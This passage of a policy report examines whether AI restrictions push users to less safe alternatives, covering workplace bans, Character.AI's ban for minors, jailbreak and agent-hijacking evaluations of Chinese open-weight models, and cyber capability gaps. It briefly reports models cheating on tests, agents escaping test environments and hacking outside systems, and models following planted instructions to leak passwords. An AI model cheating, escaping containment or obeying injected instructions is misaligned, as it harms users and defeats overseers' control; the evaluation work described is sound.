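The 44% covers more than the use of banned tools. It can include employees who paste a customer list into an approved chatbot, and it excludes those who use ChatGPT at a company with no relevant rule. In Jersey Finance's *Global Study*, only 40% said their workplace had a policy or guidance on generative AI. If the 44% refers to all employees, some must have broken more general rules, such as those on confidential data. If it refers only to employees who use AI, it amounts to about 26% of the workforce.

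A 2024 study of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. That figure doesn't measure rule-breaking, because many employers had no rule against doing so. Microsoft also sells workplace AI, so it has a commercial interest in the topic.

### Why these surveys don't show the effect of a ban

A workplace ban can increase unapproved AI use while reducing total use, because it makes existing use unapproved, just as a lower interest cap makes some existing loans illegal. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees openly use ChatGPT for work. The company bans it, 250 of them stop, and 150 continue in secret. A survey would find that unapproved use had risen from zero to 15% of employees, even though use of ChatGPT had fallen by more than half.

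Risky use can also lead to a ban. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. If other companies impose bans in response to risky use, unapproved use could be more common at companies with bans even if the bans reduce it.

The 150 employees in the example still use OpenAI's models, so they have evaded the ban without moving to an outside provider, like Italians who reached ChatGPT through a VPN. But the company may care more about its own safeguards, such as activity logs and a contract that protects its data. If all 400 had used a monitored company account before the ban, and the 150 moved to personal ones, the displacement rate from the company's point of view would be 0.375. Leaks would then increase only if personal accounts were more than 2.7 times as likely to cause them.

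People who depend heavily on AI may be the least willing to stop using it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, eight of whom worked at companies that prohibited AI. Some participants admitted to using AI secretly, and one, whom colleagues sometimes report to, had "turned a blind eye to it". The sample is too small to show how common secret use is.

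A better study would track the same employees before and after a ban and compare them with employees at companies whose rules did not change. Software that detects AI tools on work computers could replace self-reports, though it would miss use on personal phones. A company could also give an approved tool to randomly chosen departments first, to test Gomes's prediction that a monitored alternative keeps employees from turning to outside tools. The Melbourne figures suggest that it would not stop everyone, because 70% used public tools and 42% used their employer's, which means at least 12% used both.

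In IBM's 2025 breach study, organisations with a lot of unapproved AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. But IBM sells security services, and poor security in general could explain both the unapproved AI use and the costlier breaches.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of user-created characters. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). It first limited minors to two hours a day and introduced age checks. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the replacement, visual stories in which users choose how the plot develops.

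Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 American teenagers shortly before the announcement and found that only 9% used Character.AI, while 59% used ChatGPT.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) gives the most detailed account of where young users went. After the ban, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, where developers of small apps advertised to them. The Bureau spoke to four developers.

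| App | Who ran it | Reported size | Age and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seewa AI | One developer in Paris | Nearly 400 users | Tells users their chats are encrypted, but the developer can read them |
| HereHaven | One developer in Canada | Not given | The developer says core users are about 16 to 25 |
| OpenCharacter | One developer in London, who later sold it | 100,000 users | Collected no age data, and the developer could read chats |
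| AICHIKI | A married couple in Romania | Not given | Raised its declared minimum age from 13 to 16 |

The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion platforms and found that many checked age only with a tickbox. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". OpenCharacter also let users connect AI models with their safeguards removed.

These apps seem less safe than Character.AI in all three senses, but the account doesn't show how many minors moved to them. Even OpenCharacter's 100,000 users are only 0.5% of Character.AI's roughly 20 million monthly users. OpenCharacter's developer says its first users came from Character.AI communities, but some may have been adults or joined before the ban.

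The number of companion apps was also growing before the ban. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a count of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025. Adults also had reasons to leave Character.AI. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes several Reddit forums devoted to finding alternatives or resisting the company's changes. Users complained about advertisements, usage limits, new filters and the loss of their favourite models, as well as age checks.

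### Other ways young users could respond

Some minors probably kept using Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, young people still had access. This could be more harmful than the evasion in Italy, because Character.AI had previously given teenagers a version with limits on romantic and mature content, and a 15-year-old who now poses as an adult would lose those protections.

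Others may have moved to a safer service. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. The largest share (40%) used ChatGPT most often, and 37% of those who used any AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. This was the first survey in its series, so it can't show whether either figure rose after the ban. In August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around self-harm and romantic chats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026). A teenager who switched to it from Character.AI might be better protected.

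Some users wanted to stop. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a self-described teenager who was angry about the ban but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally".

A ban can also hurt people who don't switch to an alternative. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases since 2023 in which a company changed or removed an AI companion, including Character.AI's age limit. For 19 of them, it compares posts in the platforms' Reddit forums from the 90 days before the change with those from the 14 days after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the change. Several increases were larger when the change cut off or severely restricted the relationship.

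These forums include adults, and upset users may post more than others, so the results don't measure how many teenagers became distressed, but they point to a harm that the break-even condition leaves out. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) found similar distress over lost or altered companions in posts that seemed to come from teenagers, even when the posters knew the companion was artificial.

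### Legal limits on companion chatbots

Since Character.AI introduced its rule, governments have passed laws that cover many companies. New York's governor signed one on 28 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), chatbot operators must verify users' ages. For minors, a chatbot can't claim to be human, to have feelings or to have a personal relationship with the user. The bill that lawmakers passed in June allowed fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). California and other states have similar laws.

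A teenager in New York can't avoid the law by switching from Character.AI to ChatGPT, since both have to comply. Small foreign apps are more likely to escape enforcement, because New York may struggle to locate or fine a lone developer in Paris, for example. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and criticises many for copying ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans.

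China's rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, affected adults too. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed companion services in response, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, which must follow the same rules. Some users instead tried to recreate their companions by uploading old chats to other apps.

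### Age checks on pornography sites

American age checks for pornography sites are a better-measured example of what happens when some websites obey a rule and others ignore it. Louisiana's law, which took effect in January 2023, requires websites with more than a third pornographic content to verify visitors' ages using government identification or a commercial service. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in effect, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the one in Texas.

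Pornhub, the largest site, added age checks in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from nearly every other state with an age-check law in force. XVideos, a large rival based in the Czech Republic, did not comply, so its visitors could keep using the site without an age check.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect using Google searches. It compared searches in each state that had a law with an estimate based on states that had none. This synthetic control design is the same general approach that Dasgupta and Mason took to New Hampshire's bankruptcies.

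The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and methods before running the main analysis. They had already analysed Louisiana by then, and they later changed parts of the plan, including the search terms. The table shows the average effects over the first three months.

| Search term | Change on Google's 100-point scale | Change from the estimate without a law |
|---|---|---|
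| Pornhub | −33.8 | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +3.5 | +4.3% |

XVideos gained about 0.31 searches for each search Pornhub lost. Pornhub had started with about three times as many searches as XVideos, so if XVideos had 100 and Pornhub had 300, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. This displacement rate agrees with the researchers' estimate that the net reduction was about two-thirds of Pornhub's loss. The point changes seem to show XVideos replacing more than 80% of the lost searches, but they aren't directly comparable because Google scales each term to its own peak.

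The true rate could be higher because the two sites make up only about 40% of the market, and other sites that ignored the laws may have gained users too. The published version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), still concludes that overall consumption probably fell.

Searches are an imperfect measure of visits because many people use a bookmark or type in a site's address. Companies that complied have reported traffic falling by 80% or more. Lang and colleagues found that searches for both sites closely followed worldwide traffic over five years, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84, but a new law could change that relationship. Someone who had always used a Pornhub bookmark might have to search for XVideos the first time, which would exaggerate the move to XVideos. Pornhub's loss could also look larger than it was if people turned on a VPN before searching for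 it and appeared to be in another state.

The study also can't separate minors from adults. Adults who refuse to upload identification could account for most of the change, so the 0.31 figure may be weak evidence about minors, whom the laws were meant to protect.

The direction of the main results is well supported. Lang and colleagues ran the analysis 800 ways for each search term, varying the dates, methods and groups of states. Pornhub searches fell and XVideos searches rose in at least 98% of these versions, while VPN searches rose in about 81%. All the exceptions used the date a state passed its law as the starting point, instead of the date the law took effect.

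In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed open but checked ages through a system that could confirm someone was an adult without revealing their identity to the site. Searches for Pornhub still fell by about 35 points, as much as in the other states. VPN searches spiked briefly, but their average rise was small and indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that an age check alone can send many users away, while a complete block gives them more reason to get a VPN.

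### What the pornography results imply for chatbots

At a displacement rate of 0.31, Character.AI's ban would increase total harm only if the alternatives were more than 3.2 times as harmful. They might not be, partly because Character.AI's own responses were often harmful. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tested it with nine simulated users in 25 scenarios and classed 35.7% of its responses as harmful. By this measure, an app that gave a harmful response every time would be only 2.8 times as bad, which is below that threshold. But some harmful responses are much worse than others, and an app can do more damage by keeping users talking for longer.

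The rate for chatbots could also be quite different. A companion with two years of stored conversations is harder to replace than a video, so fewer people may switch. But the most attached teenagers may try hardest to find a replacement, and if they are also the most vulnerable, the rate weighted by harm would be higher than the rate for all users.

### Do refusals send people to unfiltered models?

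Adults who can still use a mainstream chatbot may leave because it refuses certain requests. *Technically Love* (2026) analysed Reddit discussions about romance with AI and found complaints about filters and policies in nine forums, including one called CharacterAI_No_Filter. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) used a separate category for discussions about joining or leaving Character.AI, which included tools users had built to help others migrate.

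Some of these people end up with models with few or no safeguards. OpenCharacter's developer said that the models users could connect would "pretty much say anything", and that most chats were romantic or sexual roleplay. A former analyst told the Bureau that some users were teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 during its security investigation is a clearer case, because the company said it switched because of the refusals.

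None of this is causal evidence. People who want sexual roleplay might choose an unfiltered model even if mainstream chatbots refused less often, and price or curiosity could also attract them. Users who accept a refusal and move on are unlikely to post about it. A chatbot company could measure the effect by applying a stricter filter to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half leave. To find out where they went, it would have to survey them or work with a company that tracks app use.

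## Tests of whether the alternatives are less safe

When a user leaves Claude for GLM-5.2, the risk of harm rises only if GLM-5.2 is less safe. Researchers can test this by giving both models the same requests. If the user is malicious, the relevant measure is how often each model helps with harmful requests, but for other users it matters more how easily an outsider can make the model act against them.

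### DeepSeek in 2025

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

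TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives similar ranges for phishing, malware and other prohibited tasks. DeepSeek's models gave detailed help in 95–100% of tests, while the American models complied in 5–12%.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, which can harm users who have done nothing wrong. An attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email telling it to forward the user's passwords. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

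CAISI has a political mandate, since the White House directed it to evaluate Chinese models and the Commerce Secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But the choice of questions can't explain a gap as large as 94% to 8%.

One of the American models, gpt-oss, is also open-weight. The 5–12% range for American models suggests that CAISI included it in the jailbreak test. If so, it resisted about as well as the closed models, and DeepSeek's poor result would reflect how the company trained its models, since releasing the weights doesn't by itself make a model answer harmful requests.

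### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Newer Chinese models have done better on some of these tests. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 clearly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage or getting past security software. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

The result was different when nobody stated a malicious purpose. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), with up to 300 steps for each, and the model never refused. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request. But a model that refused all such work would also block legitimate security staff, as the commercial models did at Hugging Face.

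In a test on sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese models but much more often, and in more detail, than American ones. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it shows how readily the models answered more than how dangerous their answers were.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it in scenarios involving emails, calendar events and documents. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. A developer who switched to it in June 2026 took on much less of this risk than the DeepSeek results suggest. CAISI's criticisms are also more credible because it reported a good result for a Chinese model.

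The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the company released the weights, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on networks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3's main limitation was skill. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

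Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and was designed with a route through it, so the result shows only that the model could break into small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it initial access.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and at first gave it only to trusted partners, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). By late September, anyone could download it.

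Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3. They report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64–100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

GLM-5.3 was also far more skilled than GLM-5.2. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's results on a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in the spring because of its hacking ability, did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6% and GLM-5.2 on none.

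Other testers also found a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

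Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions and cheated on some tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that breaks its user's rules can do damage even if the user means well. But this isn't clearly a reason to prefer closed models, because agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from test environments that summer and hacked into outside systems.

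### What changes when the weights are public

All these tests measure a model as its developer released it. The results are a reasonable guide to a hosted model, whose users can't alter it, but someone who downloads a model's weights can keep training it until it stops refusing. CAISI therefore treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse them. A good score on a refusal test is strong evidence of what an ordinary user of GLM-5.2 will experience, but very weak evidence of what a capable attacker can do with it.

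A model running on someone's own computer also has no filters or monitoring unless that person adds them. CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and GLM-5.2 without any, because that is how users would normally get each one.

Mistakes are also harder to fix once a model's weights are public. If someone finds a flaw in GLM-5.3 like the one Anthropic fixed in Fable 5, Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but attackers can keep the old one. Z.ai limited the release at first, which gave trusted partners some time to prepare, but it could not restrict access again after publishing the weights.

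None of this depends on the developer's nationality. OpenAI can't recall copies of gpt-oss, and Amazon can't recall copies of Ergo, the open-weight model it released on 1 December 2026.

How safe GLM-5.3 is depends on who runs it, since a company that hosts the model can add its own safeguards. CAISI did not test Z.ai's API or any other company's, and warns that those services might give different results, especially on safeguards. The 2025 DeepSeek results have the same limitation. A user who moves to GLM through a careful American host may therefore be better protected, and more closely monitored, than the published scores indicate. Protection could be worse through a careless host or a reseller that hides which model it supplies.

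### What developers test before release

Nobody can recall open weights after release, so testing matters most beforehand. SemiAnalysis, an American research company, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis found results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results at or before launch.

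These companies may have tested more models privately, and Chinese law requires security assessments for public AI services. The 857 releases also go back five years, to when models could do much less harm, and the figures don't include an equivalent count for American companies. The figures are good evidence that outsiders usually can't check a Chinese developer's safety work before it releases a model, but weaker evidence that the work wasn't done.

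Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a newer comparison that covers both kinds of developer. It found that leading models differ widely in how they behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models do worst.

### The case for open models

Vonk often recommends running models locally because nobody can withdraw them, raise their price or quietly change them. Vonk acknowledges that nobody can take a local model away from a criminal either. Local use also keeps data away from every AI company, as it did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in.

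That incident also complicates the idea that open models are mainly useful to attackers. Open models helped Hugging Face fight off the intruders, which, according to The Decoder, were OpenAI's closed models that had tried to hack into the company on their own. Z.ai also launched a service with GLM-5.3 to scan code for vulnerabilities, and Fasano and colleagues agree that the model can help people secure their systems.

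Outsiders can study an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have adjusted the model for the test or cut off access halfway through. But researchers may be unable to explain a model's behaviour without a full account of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which strongly favours open models, found that none of the 16 notable releases it examined included such an account, although the standard definition of open source requires one.

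Some developers also limit what an open model can do before they release it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't unlock a skill the model never learned. The table gives the results of Moonshot's own test of the ability to exploit real software flaws.

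| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Removing the material roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro is built on K3, and without the cuts the extra training would have raised the score by 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth, and the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3.

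An attacker who finds K3.1 Pro slightly too weak can also download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which did better on the same test. One developer's restraint can therefore push attackers to other models, and it would achieve more if other developers showed the same restraint. Anyone with K3.1 Pro's weights can also train it further, so it may gain the skills it lacks.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the cuts frank and unusual for a product launch, but notes that nobody outside the company could check the figures until the weights came out. The weights came out on 4 November, but the test is internal, so outsiders would still need to use a different one.

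### How far open models trail

Safeguards matter less if the model behind them can't do much harm. The usual way to compare open and closed models is by how long ago the best closed model had the same score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

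The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days of the gap have passed since. Raschka compares only models the public can use, so AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap in hacking ability is larger. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3 scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) still gave that figure in *The Epoch Brief* in late October. This estimate is more relevant than Raschka's for a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks.

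Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 earlier in 2026, CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the best American ones. Mozilla calculates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. It finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

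That forecast seems shaky, because Raschka's figures for individual launches show no steady narrowing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026.

### Weak models without safeguards and strong models with them

A model helps an attacker only if it complies with the request and is capable enough to do the task. A weaker model that never refuses could therefore enable less harm than a stronger one whose safeguards occasionally fail. The July and September 2026 results can be used to estimate how often a closed model's safeguards would have to fail for it to help an attacker as much as the open model did.

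| Test | Open model | Closed models | Failure rate at which they are equally useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits, July | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Best American models: 20 of 41 on average | 0% |
| Whole network attack, July | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | Two best results: 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 14–17% |
| Complete exploits, September | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | 57–89% |

For the network attack, a closed model that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts gives an attacker the same success rate as Kimi K3 if the closed model's safeguards fail one time in seven (about 14%). The last row also accounts for GLM-5.3's own safeguards, which Anthropic's techniques bypassed 64–100% of the time. The attacker would therefore get 32–50 exploits from GLM-5.3, or 57–89% of the 56 that Mythos Preview could build.

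In July, it was unclear which kind of model was more dangerous. Kimi K3 was probably more useful for attacking a weakly defended network, but for complete exploits, even a rare failure of a closed model's safeguards would have helped an attacker more. By September, GLM-5.3 was more useful to an attacker unless a closed model's safeguards failed more than half the time, and the evidence suggests they fail much less often than that. The June jailbreak of Fable 5 shows that they sometimes fail, but Anthropic could close that gap within weeks.

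This calculation is rough because it treats each attempt as independent, although an attacker who finds a reliable way past a filter can keep using it until the provider notices. The July and September tests also used different setups, so the 0 of 41 and 50 of 410 can't be compared. These tests cover only hacking, and most other kinds of harm have no comparable figures on both skill and safeguards.

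### What depends on the model and what depends on the host

The answer depends on which of the three meanings of "less safe" is used. On misuse, the tests support the worry about displacement. Recent Chinese open-weight models help with hacking and sensitive biology more readily than the main American hosted models, and relative harm for cyberattacks was probably well above 1 by September 2026. The results for gpt-oss suggest that how readily a model helps is partly the developer's choice. But a skilled attacker can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model too, so the country of origin hardly matters to that person, and the more capable Chinese models are better tools.

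Most of the difference in how users are treated comes from the host, which determines where their data goes. But some problems are in the model's weights and persist on any host. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI later found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An English-speaking developer might never notice the censorship, but a Chinese-speaking user would get worse service even from an American host. Vulnerability to hijacking also comes with the model, though GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese open-weight model can resist it fairly well.

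Laboratory tests can't measure accountability. An American company that hosts GLM-5.3 answers to American courts, while a person who runs it at home answers to a court only if someone can identify them. Just Security proposes holding all models, open or closed, American or foreign, to the same measurable standards, and argues that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing. That may be right for jailbreaks, but GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking casts doubt on whether it holds for every test. Hosts would also need a standard, since none of CAISI's tests examined the services through which most people would use GLM or DeepSeek.

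## Which parts of the lending comparison hold for AI

In the lending studies, the displacement rate ranges from about 0.05 for payday borrowers who went online to 0.57 for households that turned to pawnshops. AI users face different prices, suppliers and obstacles. Some of these differences should make them more likely than borrowers to move to an outside provider, and others less likely.

| | Lending | AI | Displacement in AI |
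|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | A new application, or something to pawn | Often minutes, longer for software built around one model | Larger |
| Serving one more user | Capital for every loan | Computing time, but free copies of the weights | Larger |
| Price outside | Much higher from illegal lenders | Usually lower | Larger |
| Contact with the supplier | Lender has to collect the debt | None after a download | Larger |
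| Fallback at the same provider | Often none | Often an older model | Smaller |
| Quality outside | Money is the same from any lender | Months behind on the hardest tasks | Smaller |
| Customers | Households | Include large firms with legal and security reviews | Smaller |
| Equipment | None | Scarce chips for the largest models | Smaller |
| Who is harmed | Mainly the borrower | Often strangers | Depends on who moves |

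### Switching, capacity and price

A developer on a routing platform such as OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in their code. However, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that most firms stayed with one model. In any month, at least half of the firms in its data used a single model, and most of the others did over 90% of their work with one.

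That loyalty doesn't show what they would do without their preferred model. The share using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Demirer and colleagues think most of this was experimentation. But a firm that has already tried a second model can move to it quickly if it loses the first.

Outside AI suppliers can also grow faster than outside lenders. A moneylender with $100,000 can have 200 loans of $500 outstanding, and has to find more money before making another. Model weights can be copied without limit, although each user still needs computing time. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new Kimi K3 subscribers in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Once Moonshot published the weights, other companies could host the model too. The number of companies hosting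 models on OpenRouter grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models.

Price has opposite effects in the two markets. Singapore's loan sharks charged 261% a year, which gives a borrower good reason to go without a loan. In 2025, open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar ability, which gives users a reason to switch to them. Open models can be cheaper for hacking too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

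Kimi K3 is an exception. Running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, 35% less than on Opus 4.8 but more than three times as much as on GLM-5.2.

A low outside price doesn't always raise the displacement rate, because it also draws customers away before any restriction takes effect. Closed models still handled more than 70% of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, and nearly 80% according to a separate study described by MIT Sloan. Chinese models have since overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, so many of the most price-sensitive customers have probably left already. Those who still pay for Claude seem to value something the cheaper models lack, and might prefer an older Claude model to a cheap Chinese one.

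### Models that anyone can download

Operation Choke Point could stop online lenders by cutting them off from their banks, but someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

Encryption software is a closer precedent than lending in this respect. The US government once classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and how the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. They conclude, as others have, that export controls work badly on software that people can copy almost for free.

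AI differs from encryption in two ways that favour the regulator. An encryption program runs on any computer, while the largest models need many specialised chips. A good encryption method also stays useful for years, while a downloaded model soon falls behind the best hosted ones. A restriction could therefore delay people's access to this year's model even if it fails to stop them using last year's.

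### Fallbacks, large firms and scarce chips

Mainstream lenders hardly replace payday loans when a state bans them, but an AI company that withdraws one model usually has another to offer. Demirer and colleagues found that when Anthropic released a new version of Sonnet, its mid-sized Claude model, most of the demand came from older Sonnets and very little from other companies' models. Because users moved so readily from one version to the next, many would probably go back to an older version if they lost the new one.

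Most work doesn't need the best model. In the same data, at least 90% of tokens went to models well below the most capable one available. But customers can fall back on a weaker model from the same provider only when a restriction applies to a particular model. Anthropic's ownership rule cuts the companies it covers off from every Claude model, so they have to switch providers or stop using AI.

For the few tasks that only the newest models can do, outside providers may have no adequate model for several months. Borrowers don't have this problem, because $300 from a pawnshop buys the same groceries as $300 from a payday lender. The length of the delay is hard to predict, though. AISI warned in July that the gap it had measured between open and closed models in hacking ability could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jumps two closed models made in April.

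Large firms may also switch suppliers more slowly than households, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve a new one. The market reaction to Kimi K3, a strong new Chinese model, is some evidence that investors expected this. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, Zhipu's shares fell by 35% and MiniMax's by 17%, while futures linked to Anthropic fell by only 2% and those linked to OpenAI by 5%. Investors apparently thought Kimi K3 would take more business from other Chinese developers than from American ones. The comparison is rough, because chip stocks were already falling, the war with Iran had escalated again, and the futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges.

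*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that American patents often mention Claude, ChatGPT and Llama but almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. Researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers, though, so legal caution may affect what firms disclose more than what they use.

The need for chips gives governments more control over AI than over cash lending. According to a count cited by Gomes, 39 countries had public cloud computing sites, and only 30 of those countries had suitable chips. The United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters in 2025, and China had about 15%. An American rule for hosting companies could therefore cover much of the capacity for running large models, but it would not cover compact models that fit on a laptop.

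### When the harm falls on other people

The harm from a payday loan falls mainly on the borrower. If 57 of every 100 households switch to pawnshops after a ban, the other 43 may be better off, whatever happens to the 57. Researchers can therefore learn a lot by counting how many people stop borrowing.

The number of users who switch providers can matter very little when judging a restriction meant to prevent cyberattacks, because the few users who cause most of the harm may be the ones who switch.

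Restrictions also wear off fastest for determined users. With the illustrative figures in Commey's model, only 15% of sophisticated attackers would still lack a substitute after two years, compared with 25% of ordinary defenders and most opportunistic attackers. The main reason to keep a restriction for years may therefore be to deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy.

The lending comparison holds better for rules that protect users from themselves. A teenager who becomes dependent on a companion app bears most of the harm, as a payday borrower does, so each teenager who stops using one is a potential gain. The comparison also holds fairly well for privacy rules, at least when people risk only their own data.

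### Whether restriction creates its own competitors

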